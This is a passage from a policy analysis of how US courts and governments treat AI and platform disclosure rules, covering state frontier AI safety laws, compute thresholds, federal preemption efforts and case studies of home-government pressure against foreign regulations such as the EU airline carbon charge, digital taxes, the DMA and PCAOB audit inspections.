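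Less than three weeks later, the same judges blocked part of a social media law. That part required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Platforms also had to report how many posts they had flagged and acted against in each category. The law didn't require a platform to have a policy on any of these subjects, and a lower court had accepted the reports as factual.

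Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, disagreed. He reasoned that a platform's existing rules may be commercial speech, but its opinion on what counts as hate speech is not. When California called the duty a transparency measure, he asked, "transparency into what?" The state did not argue that the duty could pass strict scrutiny. The panel did not rule on the parts of the law that required platforms to disclose the text of their terms and describe how they enforced them.

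An American version of the DSA's duty to assess risks to civic discourse would probably fail for similar reasons. Politicians who call that duty censorship therefore have some basis in American constitutional law, whatever their motives. But the First Amendment restrains American governments, not the European Commission, and a European law can be legitimate without meeting it.

### Vague wording, training data and climate risk

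The children's law returned to the same Ninth Circuit panel in March 2026, and this time the judges objected to vague wording. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), they continued to block rules against using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being, or for certain purposes not in children's "best interests". California said the first phrase would cover using data to connect a child with an abuser. The judges thought this too easy an example and asked about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. They found that the law didn't let companies tell whether such harms counted, and that it gave officials too much discretion in enforcing it.

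The panel lifted the block on other parts of the law, including a rule about estimating users' ages. It unblocked that rule partly because a company could avoid the estimate by giving every user the protections meant for children. EPIC, a privacy group that supported California, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that legislators could delete the vague terms and keep most of the substance.

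A court can therefore strike down an American rule for vagueness even when nobody objects to its subject. But the judges said they apply the standard more strictly where speech is involved, so a law requiring "adequate" protection of a model against theft would face a less strict test than one requiring "adequate" protection of public debate.

A lawsuit by Musk's company xAI over California's AB 2013 is a test case for AI developers. The law requires them to publish a summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system. The summary must cover twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether any of it is personal. xAI argued that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and indirectly tries to influence the views its models express. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued.

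The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show why. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Somebody with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. As evidence of a political motive, xAI cited a complaint about biased data, but the complaint came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, not from the law or a legislator. Bernal also rejected the argument that "high-level summary" was too vague, because a precise list of topics followed the phrase.

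The ruling was a cautious victory for California. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, and thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning later. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises its brief to the court, which argues for relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about products. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, an advocacy group on California's side, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, so xAI's lawsuit shouldn't be taken as the view of the whole industry.

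A dispute about climate change may prove just as relevant. California's SB 253 requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to describe the financial risks they face from climate change. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both laws, but a district judge left them in place. The Ninth Circuit then paused the risk reports but not the emissions reports, in a one-page order that gave no reasons (FBT Gibbons, *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*). The pause spared thousands of companies a 1 January 2026 deadline, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025).

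FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* describes how the judges at the hearing that January tried to separate standard factual data from narrative that depends on a company's judgement. A frontier developer's safety report contains both. Unlike the children's reports, the climate reports did not ask companies to judge anyone else's speech, so leaving out such judgements may not be enough to protect a risk report.

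### What the cases imply for safety reports

None of these rulings concerns a report on cyberattacks or weapons, so the table below argues by analogy.

| Part of a safety report | Closest case | Likely prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, dates of incidents, training compute | Training-data summaries, emissions figures | Good |
| How the developer tests its models and who approves a release | Terms of service and how platforms enforce them | Fairly good, but unsettled |
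| Whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is acceptable | Climate-risk reports | Uncertain |
| Whether a model's political messages harm public debate | Children's content reports | Poor |

A law might require a developer to publish that its model completed 12 of 40 simulated break-ins. That is a fact about a product, and a hospital choosing a model might want to know it. If the law also required the developer to say whether the remaining danger is "acceptable", it would be requiring an opinion, and informed people could reach different opinions from the same test.

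California would have good arguments for requiring even the opinion. The requirement would not make the developer take sides between its users, and hardly anyone defends help with nerve agents as a contribution to debate. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also about as strong as a state interest can be. The arguments against the requirement are that a safety report isn't an advertisement and that it makes a company describe its own product as a possible cause of catastrophe. Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that undercut a company's message than of those that explain how a product works. They advise legislators to ask for facts, tie them to the product and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question.

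Following that advice would leave the public less informed. A report limited to test scores is easier to defend, but a developer that knows its test was too easy would not have to admit it. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring the developer to describe the test in enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

Unlike a duty to report, a duty to encrypt a model or limit access to it doesn't require the developer to say anything. The compelled-speech cases therefore bear mainly on the paperwork around such duties, though risk-based rules rely on paperwork more than most rules do.

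The same three judges decided both 2024 cases and the 2026 one, and Smith wrote all three opinions. Another appeals court, or the Supreme Court, could rule differently.

Legal vulnerability also differs from political vulnerability. California's legislature passed the children's law unanimously, but judges still blocked parts of it. Conversely, American officials condemned the X fine even though part of it resembled an ordinary American consumer-protection case. A host regulator that applied every lesson from the Ninth Circuit could answer sincere critics well, but those lessons would help much less against a government that objects to any foreign fine on an American company.

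### Three state safety laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which closely resembles it, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for developers.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
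| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Safety framework | The developer writes and publishes its own | The developer writes and publishes its own |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

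Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois is stricter than the EU on this point, because the AI Act does not require these developers to undergo such audits.

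All three laws are risk-based. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they will assess and reduce "catastrophic" risks, defined as certain events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control. These are close to three of the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code, but California's list does not include the fourth, harmful manipulation.

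California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, so the state can enforce a promise without deciding what the promise should be. If a developer writes that it will test every new model for help with bioweapons before release, and then releases one untested, it has clearly broken its framework. If it writes only that it will "consider appropriate testing", the state has very little to enforce. This rewards vague commitments, and the companies most careful about safety may end up with the largest legal exposure.

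A developer that identifies an incident on 1 March has until 4 March to report it to New York and until 16 March to report it to California. A company subject to both laws will probably work to New York's deadline. That deadline is also shorter than the five days the EU's Code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, so an American official would find it hard to call the European deadline extreme.

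A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that meets the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. If delaying a launch for more safety work would cost a developer $20 million, one such fine won't change its decision, though several violations or the publicity might. These laws may have survived partly because they require little that would cost a developer much. They are evidence that American legislatures accept published frameworks and quick incident reports, but not that they would accept a fine of several per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

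### What a fixed threshold misses

The 10^26 threshold is clear, but it already excludes important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Most of the recent gains have come from better methods rather than more compute.

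SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the 10^26 threshold, but it has to publish a report with a new model only if that model is above the threshold. California law would not require a report for a Claude model below it, even if the model were among the most capable in the world, though Anthropic may publish one anyway. A rival that relied entirely on efficient methods might never cross the threshold and would then have none of these duties, however large its revenue.

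The gap will grow as methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach a given level of ability. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year is above the state threshold. A developer could match it with about 6.7 × 10^25 operations next year and about 2.2 × 10^25 the year after. Both later models would fall below the state threshold but remain above the EU's lower one.

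Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. That weakens one of the main attractions of a bright line such as 10^26, which is that anyone can compare a number with it. Outsiders don't have the developer's figure and apparently can't estimate it well, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer or have the power to inspect its records.

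Legislators could lower the threshold and let the revenue test spare small companies, which would help for a few years. A definition based on what models can do would stay relevant for longer but would bring back disputes about how to measure capabilities. SB 53 takes a modest middle course by having a state department review the definitions every year and recommend changes. The legislature still has to pass those changes, so the law could stay out of date even if the department recommends updating it.

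A threshold that decides who must report is easier to fix than one that decides what counts as safe. If a reporting threshold is too high, the public misses some reports, but a law that declared every model below 10^26 operations safe could give people false confidence in a dangerous one. Reporting deadlines avoid both problems because the meaning of a limit such as three days doesn't change over time.

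### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws, which is called *preemption*. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. The list was to include any laws that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, so the White House was already using the compelled-speech argument against American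 states.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following summer. By early December 2026 California's law was still in force and the other two were due to take effect on schedule. The laws have survived so far, but enforcement has barely begun in California and hasn't started in the other two states.

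The states' experience is only a partial guide to what would happen to the EU. The federal government can threaten a state's funding, but it can't put tariffs on Illinois or deny its officials visas, as it could with the EU. Unlike the EU, states also have senators, whose votes helped defeat the ban.

Congress could still change which rules apply to frontier developers. The bipartisan House draft that Law360 described would pause state rules on model development while imposing federal duties on large developers. Sokhansanj and Arnold mention another bipartisan bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data. If Congress replaced the state laws with a similar federal duty, American officials would find it harder to attack the European equivalent. If it blocked the state laws and required nothing, they would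 find it easier. A host regulator should therefore care more about what a preemption bill puts in place of the state laws than about whether it passes.

### Public opinion and the president

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8% think it is developing too slowly. A gap this wide, with majorities of both parties on the same side, is rare in American politics.

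The poll asked about the speed of AI, so it doesn't directly measure support for safety rules. Someone may think that AI is moving too fast because of jobs, schoolwork or electricity bills, and have no opinion on incident reports. It also doesn't show how much people care. Politicians can ignore a view that 64% of voters hold if hardly any of them base their vote on it, especially when companies on the other side care a great deal.

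The poll is least useful on foreign enforcement, because a voter could want stricter rules for OpenAI and still resent a fine from Brussels. Pollsters could test this by asking half of a sample whether developers should report serious incidents to an American agency, and the other half whether they should report them to a European one. A large difference would mean that support for AI safety at home offers a host regulator little protection.

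In early November 2026, President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He may have meant only that he accepts light rules and rejects heavy ones, but he made the harsher statement to leaders whose governments would be enforcing their own rules on American companies. A European official could quote the first remark to defend a narrow duty on cyber or weapons risk, but would be unwise to rely on it in a dispute over a fine.

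## Other rules that met pressure from a company's home government

Governments defended their companies against foreign rules long before the DSA, and most of those disputes had nothing to do with speech. A rule that avoids the charge of censorship can therefore still meet pressure from a company's home government.

The five disputes below differ mainly in the design of the rule. One rule relied on a calculation that any airline could do, while another imposed an open-ended duty to look for harm. In one dispute, the United States was the host regulator and China was the home state.

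### Carbon charges on foreign airlines

From January 2012 the EU required airlines to hand over one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted on flights to, from and within Europe. Airlines calculated their emissions by multiplying the weight of the fuel they burned by 3.15, so a flight that used 60 tonnes of kerosene needed 189 permits. At the late-2012 price of about €7 each, those permits would have cost about €1,300, but airlines got most of their permits free. Sandbag (2013), a climate campaign group, calculated that the scheme cost Ryanair €0.13 per passenger and that Ryanair charged each passenger €0.25 for it.

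With sums this small, the dispute was mostly about jurisdiction. The EU counted emissions over the whole flight, including the part outside Europe. The law firm HFW's *EU ETS update* (2013) explains that opponents argued this breached other countries' sovereignty over their airspace. The EU's highest court had rejected a challenge by American airlines in December 2011, but foreign governments still objected.

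China told its airlines in February 2012 not to take part. It also froze purchases of at least 45 Airbus planes worth about €10 billion, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, and Indian airlines refused to report their emissions. Congress then passed a law against the scheme. According to NBAA (2012), the American business aviation association, the law left it to the Secretary of Transportation to decide, after a public hearing, whether to forbid American operators to comply. It also required officials to protect those operators from the cost.

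On 12 November 2012 the Commission announced it would suspend the charge for flights into and out of Europe. The House of Representatives gave the American bill its final approval the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Update on Controlling Greenhouse Gases from International Aviation*. The law therefore came too late to cause the suspension, although the Commission could anticipate it. American pressure was also not the only cause, because China's freeze on Airbus orders was already costing Europe money.

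The rule survived, but in 2012 it covered only 84 million tonnes of emissions, 40% of the planned 210 million. Of the 1,169 airlines and other operators it still covered, 1,043 met their obligations. Sandbag notes that these included Delta, Cathay Pacific and Japan Airlines, whose governments had all opposed the scheme. The US Secretary of Transportation never used the power to forbid compliance.

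Business Travel News reported that the suspension would end automatically, and the full charge would return, if the UN's aviation body had not agreed a global scheme by autumn 2013. That autumn the UN body agreed only to design one by 2016. EU legislators then passed a new law to keep long-haul flights exempt, and renewed the exemption in 2017 and 2023.

Vihma and van Asselt (2014), in *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*, attribute the opposition to power politics more than to the details of the scheme. If so, a vaguer rule would have met the same resistance, and the case is weak evidence against clear rules. But the scheme's scope did matter, because charging for emissions outside European airspace gave the EU's opponents their best legal argument. A charge on only the European part of each flight would have raised less money but been easier to defend.

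### Digital taxes and the Digital Markets Act

A digital services tax applies to a large technology company's revenue from a country's users, whether or not the company makes a profit there. Canada's tax was 3% of Canadian digital revenue above C$20 million a year, and only groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million had to pay. A company with C$1 billion in Canadian digital revenue would have owed C$29.4 million a year. The tax reached back to 2022, so the first bill would have covered three years.

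President Trump called Canada's digital services tax a "blatant attack" on American technology companies and broke off trade talks with Canada on Friday 27 June 2025 (TechRepublic's *Canada Withdraws Digital Services to Restore US Trade Talks*). Canada announced that Sunday that it would rescind the tax, one day before the first payments were due (The Nightly's *Canada rescinds Digital Services Tax after Trump cuts off US trade talks* (2025)). The government said it was acting "in anticipation of" a wider trade agreement (Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025)). The two countries did not reach an agreement by the 21 July target, and on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

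Here the tax's precision probably hurt Canada, because the government had to decide publicly, within a weekend, whether to collect the money, postpone the deadline or cancel the tax.

Several European digital taxes survived the same pressure, applied more slowly. *Section 301* of the US Trade Act lets the government impose tariffs on countries whose practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory. The US Trade Representative's list, *Section 301 Investigations*, includes investigations of digital taxes in 11 jurisdictions, opened in 2019 and 2020. The US announced tariffs first on France, then on Austria, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and others, but suspended them before collecting anything. In October 2021, the five governments named here promised to drop their taxes once a new global system for taxing multinationals took effect. That system stalled, and the taxes stayed in place past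 the deadline. Britain also kept its tax in its May 2025 trade deal with the Trump administration. India, another of the original targets, dropped its levies in 2024 and 2025.

Dependence on American trade explains why some of these taxes survived better than clarity does, since all of them were clear. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, a far larger share than Britain or France does. The Europeans also negotiated as a group in 2021, with an American administration that wanted a global tax agreement. By June 2026 Trump was threatening 100% tariffs on goods from EU countries that planned new digital taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). That threat concerned future taxes, and it may be easier to stop a government from adopting a rule than to make it repeal one.

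The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, lists what they must and must not do. For example, an app store must let developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and a search engine must not favour its owner's other services. Applying the list takes judgement, but less than deciding whether a company has reduced a risk enough. The companies under the law include Amazon, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, all of which are American. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, treats the law as discriminatory and sets out how the United States could retaliate.

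The Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA on 23 July 2026. The US trade representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU–US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, promised "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). Trump had already threatened such an investigation in September 2025, over an antitrust fine on Google (The Washington Times, 2025), but that threat evidently didn't stop the next fine. Even ITIF (2026), which supports the pressure, complained in July that the EU's general approach to American companies "has not changed".

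The courts have also helped the Commission. Apple lost a challenge to the DMA two weeks before the Google fine (AFP, *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules*, 2026).

It is harder to tell whether the Commission is holding back. The fine was about 0.25% of Alphabet's annual revenue, and the DMA allows up to 10%. The Commission could be acting cautiously or saving large fines for repeat offenders. The US trade representative said in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". If the Commission makes concessions in such talks, outsiders may not hear of them for years.

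The threat has also changed form since Canada gave way. Superville and Binkley note that the Supreme Court has struck down Trump's biggest tariffs, and that the administration turned to Section 301 instead. The Section 301 process is slow. A separate investigation into the manufacturing capacity of 16 economies opened on 11 March 2026 and led to findings on 14 of them on 25 November. By early December it had still produced only proposed tariffs, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The proposal would cap tariffs on the EU at 15%.

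USTR (2026) bases those tariffs on industrial overcapacity, so counting them as punishment for the DMA would be a mistake. They may even weaken threats over technology rules, because the EU gains less by dropping the fine if it expects tariffs whatever it does about Google.

American officials can make more precise threats. The US trade representative's office named European companies that have enjoyed access to the American market, including SAP, DHL and the French AI developer Mistral, and noted that US law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). Restricting Mistral would hurt a competitor of the American developers that the EU is trying to regulate.

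### The EU's corporate due diligence law

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 is the closest of these rules to the AI Act in design. It requires large companies to look for human-rights and environmental harm in their own operations and supply chains, and to prevent or reduce it. How much they must do depends on the company and the risk. The directive does not regulate online speech, but legislators still cut it back before any company had to comply.

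| | Law of 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Victims' right to sue | Common EU rules | Left to national law |
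| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |
| First companies must comply | 2027 | 2029 |

The US pressed the EU to weaken its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. In a joint trade statement of 21 August 2025, the EU promised to try to ensure that the directive did not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. It said it would propose changes to the rules on civil liability and climate plans, and work on American concerns about applying the directive to companies from countries with good rules of their own. In October, the US energy secretary and Qatar's energy minister wrote to EU leaders asking them to repeal the directive or remove its most damaging parts.

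But the Commission had already proposed the first cuts on 26 February 2025, including the removal of the common rules on civil liability, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). European business groups had complained about the law for years, and in May 2025 the leaders of Germany and France called for its repeal. The European Coalition for Corporate Justice (2026), which campaigned for the law, blames "relentless corporate lobbying" for weakening it. The August promise therefore partly repeated what the EU had already decided to do.

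The final text helps to separate the influence of European companies from that of the American government. Both wanted fewer companies covered, less liability and no climate plans, and they got all three. The American government's main separate demand was relief for companies based in countries with good rules of their own. European companies had little reason to support this, since it would have left them with costs that their American competitors avoided. The demand failed, and the amended law still covers large non-EU companies.

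It is less clear whether American pressure made the cuts deeper. The Commission's first proposal did not change this law's size thresholds, but the member states' governments backed the higher thresholds in June 2025, two months before the joint statement. The European Parliament had also moved to the right in the 2024 election, so its largest group could pass deeper cuts with votes from parties further to the right. The two kinds of lobbying are also sometimes hard to separate, because American companies such as ExxonMobil campaigned in Brussels themselves.

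The amendments entered into force on 18 March 2026 (Exten-Wright, 2026, *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*). Nobody can judge how well the law is enforced or obeyed until companies have to comply. But the law did not keep its original scope, and that is a warning for AI regulation. A rule is weakest before it applies, when companies know what it will cost them and nobody can yet point to harm it has prevented. A company's home government then only has to support the rule's domestic opponents, who are already winning.

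### American inspections of Chinese companies' auditors

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. These include foreign firms, and the board inspects auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions. For over a decade, China did not allow full inspections there, citing state secrets laws among other arguments (DLA Piper, 2022). During that time, American investors were buying shares in companies whose auditors the board could not fully inspect.

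China could resist without tariffs by refusing inspectors access to the documents and people they wanted to see, because it controlled both. A home state would be using the same method if it told AI developers to withhold test results from a foreign regulator.

Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. Each year, the PCAOB had to decide whether it could fully inspect auditors in each jurisdiction. After three consecutive years without full access, the US securities regulator had to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not fully inspect (CCH). The PCAOB made its first adverse finding on China in December 2021. Two more would have led to bans in early 2024, and over 200 companies were at risk, according to Greenberg Traurig's *PCAOB Announces Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Public Accounting Firms* (2022).

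China began to soften its position in April 2022 (Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies*, 2022) and signed an agreement with the PCAOB in August. More than 30 PCAOB staff then inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong (China Briefing's *US Securities Body Gains Full Access to Audit Records*). In December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time, and reset the three-year clock. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) credits the delisting law with giving the board its leverage.

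The board's first reports on these inspections, published in May 2023, found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had reviewed.

The board has an obvious interest in praising the law that strengthened it, and two other changes helped bring about China's agreement. Chinese technology shares had fallen sharply and the economy was weak, so Beijing had more reason to keep foreign investors. Some of the most sensitive companies also left New York. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced in August 2022 that they would delist, which made it easier for China to open the remaining audit files. Even so, the timing fits the law's deadline well, since China had refused for years when delay carried no penalty and agreed in the first full year after the countdown began.

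### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The age limit is a bright line, but compliance is partly a matter of judgment because platforms must take "reasonable" steps to enforce it. Finding a 14-year-old with an account doesn't prove a breach. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has to show that the platform should have done more.

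The censorship charge did appear in this case. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, asked Commissioner Julie Inman Grant to testify. In his letter, he called her a "noted zealot for global takedowns" and said that enforcement of Australia's Online Safety Act threatened Americans' speech (BBC's *US congress calls Australia's internet regulator to testify*). Sky News (2025) reported that the letter focused on orders to remove posts, including outside Australia. The power to issue those orders is separate from the age limit, although Jordan sent the letter three weeks before the limit began.

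By February 2026, Inman Grant faced a threat of contempt proceedings and was still refusing to comply, according to Biometric Update's *Australia's eSafety Commissioner stands firm in face of US demands*. The article also links the dispute to the age limit. A summons from Congress harms Australia far less than a tariff would.

Since then the Australian government has made the law tougher. The maximum penalty was A$49.5 million when the ban began. A bill introduced in June 2026 proposed to double it and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines*). By October the maximum was A$109.2 million, and Inman Grant was using new powers to prepare court cases against Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok (The News International (2026), in *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban*).

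Compliance is much weaker. The regulator surveyed 10- to 15-year-olds before and after the ban. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but 81.5% had still used such a platform in the previous four weeks (EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026)). Some of that use is legal, since a child can watch many videos without an account. Even so, the fall in accounts is small for a rule meant to end them. Foreign pressure is a poor explanation for the weak compliance, because checking ages is hard and platforms lose users when they do it well.

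The main threat to Australia's social media ban for children comes from within the country. On 3 and 4 November, the High Court heard two challenges, one from a Sydney rights group and one from the American company Reddit. Both challengers argue that the ban restricts political communication (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). The government's lawyers called the ban a "modest" step to reduce harm (Reuters, *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*, 2026). American critics of the law can now quote an Australian argument against it. One former plaintiff, a 16-year-old, also called the ban a step towards censorship.

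The US may have held back more because of the subject of Australia's age limit than because the rule is clear. The Daily Beast describes support for a similar ban among Trump's supporters and from Rahm Emanuel, a possible Democratic candidate for president. If the White House imposed tariffs on Australia over the age limit, it would be attacking a policy that many American parents want.

### The results compared

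The table splits the second dispute into three, because Canada's tax, the European taxes and the DMA had different results.

| Rule | Type of rule | Home state's charge | Still in law? | Enforced? | Obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon charge on airlines | Bright-line | Breach of sovereignty | Within Europe only | Within Europe only | Mostly, where it applied |
| Canada's digital tax | Bright-line | Discrimination | Government promised repeal | No | Never tested |
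| European digital taxes | Bright-line | Discrimination | Yes, through the 2019–2021 dispute | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Markets Act | Fairly clear | Discrimination | Yes | Yes, with fines well below the maximum | Partly, with court challenges |
| EU due diligence law | Discretionary | Cost, overreach | Yes, but much narrower | Not yet | Not yet |
| US audit inspections | Fairly clear | Breach of sovereignty, state secrets | Yes | Yes, from 2022 | Yes, after a decade of refusal |
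| Australia's age limit | Mixed | Censorship, overreach | Yes, with higher penalties | Court cases in preparation | Weakly |

Only the Australian law faced significant accusations of censorship, and the pressure against it was among the mildest. The airlines' permits, Canada's tax and the Google fine had little or nothing to do with speech, but governments responded with a freeze on aircraft orders, an end to trade talks and threats of tariffs. China resisted audit inspections for years without mentioning free speech. When a rule isn't about speech, the home government can still object on grounds of sovereignty, discrimination or cost.

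Avoiding content-linked duties still has some value, because companies can publicly oppose such duties on principle by calling them censorship. But a regulator that avoids them should expect a dispute anyway once it imposes costs on an important foreign company.

### Which explanation fits best

**Clarity** is a poor predictor of whether a rule survives pressure. The two clearest rules that met heavy pressure, the EU's carbon charge on long-haul flights and Canada's digital services tax, both gave way, while similar taxes in Europe survived. The EU also cut back its discretionary due diligence law, but mainly because European companies wanted it to. Clarity seems to affect how a government retreats more than whether it does, since the EU and Canada both had to back down in public.

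**Market leverage** fits better, provided it means the balance between what each side can withhold from the other. The size of the host's market is not enough on its own. The EU had a huge market in 2012 but still gave way over aviation because China could cancel Airbus orders. Canada has more people than Australia but depends far more on the United States, which receives only about a twentieth of Australia's goods exports. Washington could hurt Canada within days but has much less to use against Australia.

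In the audit dispute, leverage helped the host country, the United States, because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money and hardly any other market could replace it. But the United States had the same leverage during the years when China refused, so leverage alone can't explain why China agreed in 2022.

**An automatic trigger** best explains that timing. Before 2020, American officials had to choose to punish Chinese companies, and every year they could find a reason to wait. Afterwards, a ban would follow automatically unless China gave access or Congress changed the law. Beijing could not expect Congress to change it, because the law had passed both houses without recorded opposition.

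The airlines' trigger failed because EU legislators could change the default and had good reasons to. If they had done nothing, the full charge would have returned, along with the dispute with China, India and the United States, so they passed a new exemption. A trigger works only if it would impose a larger loss on the other side than on the host, and if the legislators who wrote it still want it when the date set in the statute arrives.

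The American law left some room for judgement, because the PCAOB had to decide whether access was "complete" and could have been generous. If the board decided that access was incomplete, the punishment was automatic. This division could suit a technical field such as AI. Experts would judge whether a developer had given them proper access to a model, but no official could cancel the punishment to protect a trade deal.

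Suppose a law automatically suspended sales of a model to new business customers if its developer refused a required evaluation for 90 days. The developer would know the penalty for refusing, and its home government would have to persuade a legislature rather than one commissioner. But if European hospitals and banks already relied on the model, they would press their governments to repeal the rule before day 90. The threat would be more believable if the law started with a smaller penalty, such as a ban on selling the developer's next model.

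**Allied support** helps explain some outcomes. The European governments with digital taxes negotiated together in 2021 and kept their taxes, while Canada faced Trump alone. In 2012, China, India, Russia and the United States jointly opposed the airline charge. But the PCAOB won access without a coalition. Australia introduced its age limit first, though Denmark and Malaysia had announced similar plans before it took effect. Allies seem to help mainly when a host lacks leverage.

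Most of the outcomes fit the balance of leverage between the two sides. An automatic trigger helped in the one case where the host already had the stronger position. For AI, this suggests that the strength of the EU's position depends less on how a duty is worded than on how much American developers need European customers and how much Europe needs American trade, defence and AI models. Dependence on American AI models had no equivalent in the earlier disputes. An airline passenger can usually choose another carrier, but a European company that has built its products on an American model may not find an equally good one elsewhere.

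### Limits of the comparison

The seven cases in the table are too few to separate the four explanations. If each factor is either present or absent, the cases cover at most seven of the 16 possible combinations. Several factors also occur together. Rules backed by the strongest markets often have the best-funded regulators and courts as well.

The cases were chosen to vary in the design of the rule, so they are not a representative sample of such disputes. They are also well known, so they exclude foreign rules that a home government stopped privately and rules that a regulator enforced without objection. Leaving out the first group makes pressure look weaker than it is, and leaving out the second makes it look stronger.

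Leverage is hard to judge separately from the outcome. In hindsight Canada looks weak and the EU strong, but few people in 2011 would have predicted that the EU would give up most of its airline charge within a year. Trade shares give some independent evidence, but they don't measure how much harm a government will accept to keep a rule it cares about.

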